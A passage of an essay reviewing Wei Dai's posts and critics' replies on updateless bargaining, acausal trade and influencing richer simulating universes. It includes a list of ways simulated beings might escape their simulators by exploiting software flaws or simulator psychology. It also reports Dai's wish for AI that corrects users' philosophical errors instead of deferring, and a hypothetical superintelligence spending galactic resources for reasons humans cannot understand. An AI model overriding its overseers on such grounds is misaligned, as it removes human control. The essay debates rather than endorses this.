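*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason to honor such deals. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will play Nesov's game with a digit of pi in place of the coin. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay, which amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI willing to bet on digits of pi would take it. The program should then pay even after it has proved that the digit is even, when the winning case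 looks logically impossible.

Some people find that absurd. A commenter on Dai's bargaining problem argued that once both sides know the digit, the loser has nothing to offer and the winner should keep everything. When asked whether the winner should have turned down the swap before calculating the digit, the commenter eventually admitted to being confused. A comment on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of open problems that Dai posted in November 2025, similarly argues that calculating the digit shows there is no other universe to bargain over. But Tom could say the same about the large universe once he knows that ours is small. Anyone who accepts the argument about the digit must either release Tom from the deal too, which means giving up the UDT step altogether, or explain why physics and mathematics are different.

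Uncertainty about the size of the universe is both physical and mathematical. How dark energy behaves is a physical question, but whether a given set of physical laws allows endless computation is partly a mathematical one, and someone might know the laws for years before working out the answer. If only ignorance of physics counts, the delegates can trade over the first question but not the second.

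The starting point also affects the terms of the vote trade, but Dai's conclusion depends more on the person's moral beliefs than on the odds at the time. Someone who adopted total utilitarianism only after astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating had no utilitarian delegates before then to trade away votes.

### Deals from now on

Dai's second question was whether his delegates should make such deals in the future, since cosmology and the nature of physical computation are still uncertain. Ordinary expected-value reasoning is enough to recommend such a deal, without UDT, because both sides expect to gain by the probabilities they have today. One commenter saw no theoretical reason against making one, provided the person could stick to it.

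Refusing to trade can also lead to a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory, and not only in a parliament. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* showed that the same problem can arise from always following the theory you find most likely, and from several other methods that avoid comparing value across theories.

Sticking to the deal is the harder part, because the utilitarian delegates will want their votes back if the universe turns out to be small, and the others will if it turns out to be large. Nesov mentioned that a standard remedy in his own game is to sign a contract beforehand that costs you $1,000 if you refuse to pay the $100. A donor could similarly put money in a trust that supports different causes depending on what astronomers find. Future attention and effort are harder to bind this way.

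The delegates also can't trade over decisions made before the evidence arrives. Money spent today on preventing extinction helps in both universes, and nobody can spend it in just one of them. The answer may take a very long time, so a practical contract would need to depend on something people can check sooner, such as whether measurements over the next twenty years show dark energy fading. Until then, the utilitarian delegates would keep their say over everything the contract doesn't cover.

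## Influencing larger universes: the 2018 sequel and its critics

Total utilitarians who reject the unmade deal may still be disappointed that our universe isn't larger. Dai wrote *Beyond Astronomical Waste* partly for them. He asked whether anything could matter much more than filling this universe with worthwhile lives, and suggested that our decisions might affect far richer universes.

These richer universes would exist alongside ours, unlike the large universe of the 2014 post, so people can care about them without honoring an imaginary bargain. The argument instead requires that such universes exist and that we can influence them.

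### How our decisions might reach other universes

Dai took the first premise from the physicist Max Tegmark, who proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically and that our universe is one of them. Dai called this the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis. (In the comments he acknowledged that Tegmark now uses the name for a narrower claim, that our own physical reality is a mathematical structure. Dai's argument needs the broader one, and it is hard to see what observation could test it.)

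If every structure exists, some universes have far more computing power than ours, and computers in some of them run exact simulations of our history. The people in an exact simulation decide whatever we decide, and their decisions may have effects in the richer universe outside. One reader thought Dai was assuming that we probably live in a simulation, but another explained that the argument only requires simulated copies of us to exist somewhere, because we choose for them as well as for ourselves. UDT likewise evaluates a choice by adding up its consequences everywhere the agent makes it.

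Dai listed five ways for simulated people to get out into the richer universe:

- They exploit a flaw in the software or hardware that runs them. This might work even if nobody set up the simulation and a very large universe just happens to contain one.
- They exploit a flaw in the psychology of the simulators.
- The simulators let them out from altruism or some other moral motive.
- They make an acausal trade with the simulators.
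- The simulators have some other reason to release them, such as wanting someone to talk to.

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its reasoning about what the other will do. Suppose our descendants work out that beings in a richer universe want as many sculptures as possible to exist in any universe, and that sculptures take few resources to make here. Our descendants make them if they conclude that those beings will predict this and support worthwhile lives in return. Nothing passes between the two universes. Neither side gains by cheating if each can predict the other well enough to cooperate only with cooperators. A commenter brought up a related idea, in which agents cooperate because they think alike rather than because they model each other, and Dai considered it a special case of acausal trade.

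We might influence a universe that isn't simulating us. Beings there might have a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can always tell whether a program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do. They could ask it about a program that traces our history and stops only if our descendants build a certain machine. Our descendants' choice would determine the answer, and so affect what those beings do. A commenter pointed out that on one version of Tegmark's view only computable structures exist, which rules out halting oracles. But Dai thought superintelligent beings might be able to predict our decisions without an oracle or a full simulation.

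Dai suggested that a superintelligence descended from us would first decide whether trying to influence larger universes was wise, then spend some of our universe's resources finding richer universes that depend on our decisions and working out how best to act. He wasn't recommending that anyone try this now.

### Philosophical competence

Dai concludes that our civilization should become better at philosophy. People could waste an enormous amount of value by never noticing that they can affect richer universes, miscalculating the value of trying, or misjudging the value of whatever strange things exist there, and no experiment would reveal these mistakes. He therefore wants advanced AI to be good at philosophy as well as everything else, so that it can correct its users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

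Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and Dai's main critic in the comments, agreed that we need better philosophy but didn't think the case for it depended on other universes. He argued that even a utilitarian who cares only about our universe has to learn the best way to organize matter. Dai answered that some people think we already know enough to capture most of the value in our universe, for example by eliminating suffering, and that this view is much less plausible for richer universes.

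They also disagreed about deference. Christiano imagined an AI that defers to people who are free to learn, deliberate and later build a wiser AI. Dai feared that people whose AI was very capable at everything except philosophy wouldn't choose to do this, or would corrupt their own values with its help. This worry is just as serious if ours is the only universe. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepted that the highest expected value probably lies outside the known universe, but thought we should still do much the same things: keep humanity alive, improve its values and build safe AI.

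### The simulation argument and Pascal's mugging

Dai expected readers to think of Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors, almost none that survive choose to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. Dai replied that Bostrom considered simulators in a universe like ours, but not the possibility that we are being simulated in much richer universes or that this could be a source of great value.

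A commenter thought Bostrom's argument might still make Dai's plan harder. If most simulations of us run in worlds like ours, which are themselves simulations, we might have to get through many such layers to reach a rich universe. Dai first answered that richer universes also simulate us directly, and we can choose to act for the sake of those copies. He then conceded a drawback, which is that the copies in ordinary worlds would use resources on this too. A superintelligence might limit this by waiting until our history was no longer interesting enough for many worlds like ours to simulate.

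Dai also considered whether his argument was a form of Pascal's mugging, but he wasn't sure. In that puzzle, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. If the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to show that you should pay. He thought a solution to the puzzle might show that we shouldn't try to leave a simulation, but he didn't think the analogy was close enough to make this very likely. He added that he wasn't asking anyone to pay the mugger, only to get into a position to work out the right thing to do.

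This is a good answer for now, because better philosophy would be useful anyway, but it postpones the problem. One commenter imagined a superintelligence announcing that, for reasons beyond our understanding, it would put 99.99 percent of the energy in every reachable galaxy into something that looked like senseless waste. Deciding whether to allow that would be very like deciding whether to accept the mugger's offer.

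### Whether a larger universe is worth much more

Dai's argument also assumes that what happens in richer universes matters much more than what happens here. He divided total utilitarianism into unbounded and bounded versions. In the unbounded version, value keeps rising with the number of good lives. He admitted that it is unclear how this can work formally, but thought that if it can, it very likely favors trying to control richer universes. In the bounded version, he saw no reason why richer universes couldn't still be worth several orders of magnitude more than ours, unless the limit on value is particularly low.

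Weighting universes by simplicity gives one bound on how much more other universes can matter than ours. Each extra bit in the shortest description of a universe halves its weight, and the weights of all universes add up to no more than 1. If our universe takes 500 bits to describe, its weight is about one part in 3 × 10^150, so all the others together can't matter more than about 3 × 10^150 times as much. That ratio is huge but far smaller than 3^^^3. The commenter who raised this kind of weighting agreed with Dai that the gain could be orders of magnitude, and objected only to using 3^^^3 as an illustration.

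Christiano doubted that the difference was so large. Dai replied that each way of spreading concern over a universe should have its own delegates in the Moral Parliament. He proposed a test in which our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 or 10^(10^120) operations and we can't influence any other, so the test is about the 2014 kind of large universe. Dai expected more than 80 percent of his delegates who care about astronomical waste to value the larger one at least 100 times as much. Christiano said 50 or 60 percent.

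Christiano had also warned that averages of such ratios can mislead. Suppose 80 percent of the delegates think the larger universe is worth 100 times as much as the smaller one, and the rest think the two are worth the same. If every delegate gives the smaller universe a value of 1, the larger one averages 80.2. But if the same delegates, with the same opinions, give the larger one a value of 1, the smaller one averages 0.208, which makes the larger one worth only about 4.8 times as much. Christiano later spoke of a fivefold ratio, and Dai couldn't see where it came from; the second calculation may explain it.

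In the 2014 trade, each delegate acts on its own values, so no average is needed. Tom's deal requires a value ratio of 10, and a delegate who sees a hundredfold difference is well above that. So even on Christiano's numbers, at least half the delegates who care about astronomical waste would have wanted such a deal. The average matters more when deciding how much effort to spend on other universes. But Christiano thought they were much harder to influence than ours, except by trade, so a fivefold difference in value would change little.

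Another commenter, apparently the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, asked about a theory that multiplies total well-being by the exponential of the population. Hardly anyone would find it plausible, but in a large enough universe it would outweigh every other theory. He therefore normalizes theories before comparing them, dividing each one's values by the highest expected value achievable if that theory alone guided every decision. Dai said he was assuming something similar. Dai's argument was about what the total utilitarian part of a person should want, and he didn't mean that this part should override the others because its numbers are bigger.

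### When larger universes always dominate

Christiano made a stronger objection in the comments on his 2022 post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. He described several ways in which there might be far more happy lives than we think, with rough probabilities:

- Civilizations that use reversible computing might last extraordinarily long (at least 5 percent).
- They might also get exponential returns on the resources they gather early (1 percent).
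- Our universe might already be unimaginably vast, with many civilizations beyond our reach (20 percent).
- Every possible set of physical constants might be realized somewhere (5 percent).

Each of these possibilities could multiply the number of lives by 10^100 or more, which easily makes up for its low probability. But they imply different priorities. If early resources bring exponential returns, spreading through space quickly might matter most. If the universe is already vast, avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Someone who bases decisions on the largest possibility can always find a larger one, or combine several, and reach the opposite conclusion.

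Christiano compared this to the St. Petersburg game, in which you win $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, and double with each further toss. Each toss adds a dollar to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, and rearranging the outcomes can make the game look better than itself. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant replied to the post that unbounded utilities are fine as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. If the chances of winning $2, $4 and $8 were 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, and so on, the expected winnings would be only $1.

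But it is hard to see why the real probabilities should fall that fast. Christiano thought some universes with 3^^^3 people were only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours. A number like 3^^^3 is easy to describe, so a rule that favors simple universes barely lowers the probability of a universe with that many people. Simplicity limits how much a universe can matter if simplicity determines the universe's share of a fixed total, but not if it determines a probability that we multiply by the number of people.

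Nate Soares, another AI researcher, wasn't convinced that our actual situation was this paradoxical. He thought that parts of the universe we can't affect shouldn't influence our choices, and that errors would limit how long a reversible computer could run. He also suspected that some of the larger possibilities didn't make sense. But Dai asks us in the sequel to take some of the strangest possibilities seriously, so Soares's reply gives him little support.

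Christiano's own solution was to value flourishing within a universe almost in proportion to its amount, but to treat large universes as not much more important than small ones. He might care twice as much about a universe of size 10^30 as about an equally simple one of size 10^20, but not 10^10 times as much. Each life would then matter less in a larger universe, which Soares found counterintuitive. But with a ratio of only 2, Tom would turn down Eve's deal, and preventing waste in our own universe would remain very important.

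### Resources as currency

Christiano's other reply applies even to people who care only about richer universes. If acausal trade is possible, whoever controls our universe's resources can exchange them for influence elsewhere. People decide how hard to work by what their work will earn, even if they have no use for what they produce. In the same way, the value of resources here depends on what everyone with resources to trade would give for them, and some of these traders presumably want things that a universe like ours can provide. So a utilitarian who thinks our universe is too small to matter should still prevent waste in it, to have something to trade.

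This counts against the 2014 conclusion, in which the utilitarian delegates give up their influence here because it is nearly worthless to them. Suppose Tom can exchange resources in the small universe for influence in existing universes as rich as the large one in his deal. He should refuse Eve's terms if a dollar here buys more than ten cents' worth of influence there. Otherwise the deal still benefits him. Nobody knows the exchange rate, and it could be very low.

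Dai answered that he wasn't assuming such trade would happen. He didn't think it much more likely to work than the other routes on his list, and he was comparing them with simply creating worthwhile lives in this universe. He was writing mainly for people who had never considered doing anything else. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on such trade, but Dai's own plan also uses some of our universe's resources to find and influence richer ones. A utilitarian who hopes the plan will work has a reason to keep some influence here even if no one is willing to trade.

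Christiano had some sympathy for the 2014 argument. In another discussion he said he felt strongly that people should make the trades they would have agreed to before knowing their own position. But he thought the selfish side had little to gain. He divided his resources about equally between himself and others, and estimated that spending everything on himself would make his life only 10 to 20 percent better.

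*Universes can specialize* (2026) extends the market idea. If universes differ in what they are good at producing, each should make what it has a comparative advantage in, and ours would end up filled mostly with things that others value. According to the post, though, the traders might do better to agree on a single compromise goal, in which case comparative advantage may not matter. They might also agree beforehand to give each party more power in futures where more is at stake by its values, which is Tom and Eve's deal on a larger scale.

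A commenter objected that people can't benefit from goods that never reach them. That is true of anyone who cares only about their own surroundings, but a total utilitarian values good lives wherever they are. Another commenter argued that nothing we do can change what other universes produce, so any sacrifice for them is a pure loss. The reply was that beings who can predict us may cooperate only if we do. This reply, like Eve's side of the unmade deal, depends on whether the other party would really have done its part.

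### Dai's views since 2018

Dai still thinks the subject is neglected. In 2025 he included the possibility of influencing vastly larger universes in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his list of problems he wants AI researchers and policymakers to understand. He doubted that these people could all come to understand them, but hoped that future AI advisers might. Many of the problems are philosophical, so that depends on how good the advisers are at philosophy.

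The same year, he revised a view he had held since 2010. He had suggested then that people should think of themselves as all their copies at once, but might act mostly for the sake of the copy outside any simulation, because its decisions could have the most far-reaching effects. By 2025 he considered influence through simulated copies about equally important. He now believed richer universes probably exist and run more simulations of him than he had thought, and that simulators might have many motives besides interest in their ancestors. His own good fortune also seemed to him more likely in a simulation. And he had less hope of influencing the world outside any simulation, because he thought our civilization was handling AI so badly. The main practical effect is that he writes with possible simulators in mind as an extra audience. When someone asked how he could reason about such things,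 he agreed that it was very difficult and called his view a best guess.

In March 2026, Dai commented in a discussion of Bostrom's estimates of how many lives the reachable universe could support. He said that when he reads bad news, he often thinks, "at least we're not in a much bigger/richer universe!" and then wonders what the news implies about what is happening in those universes.
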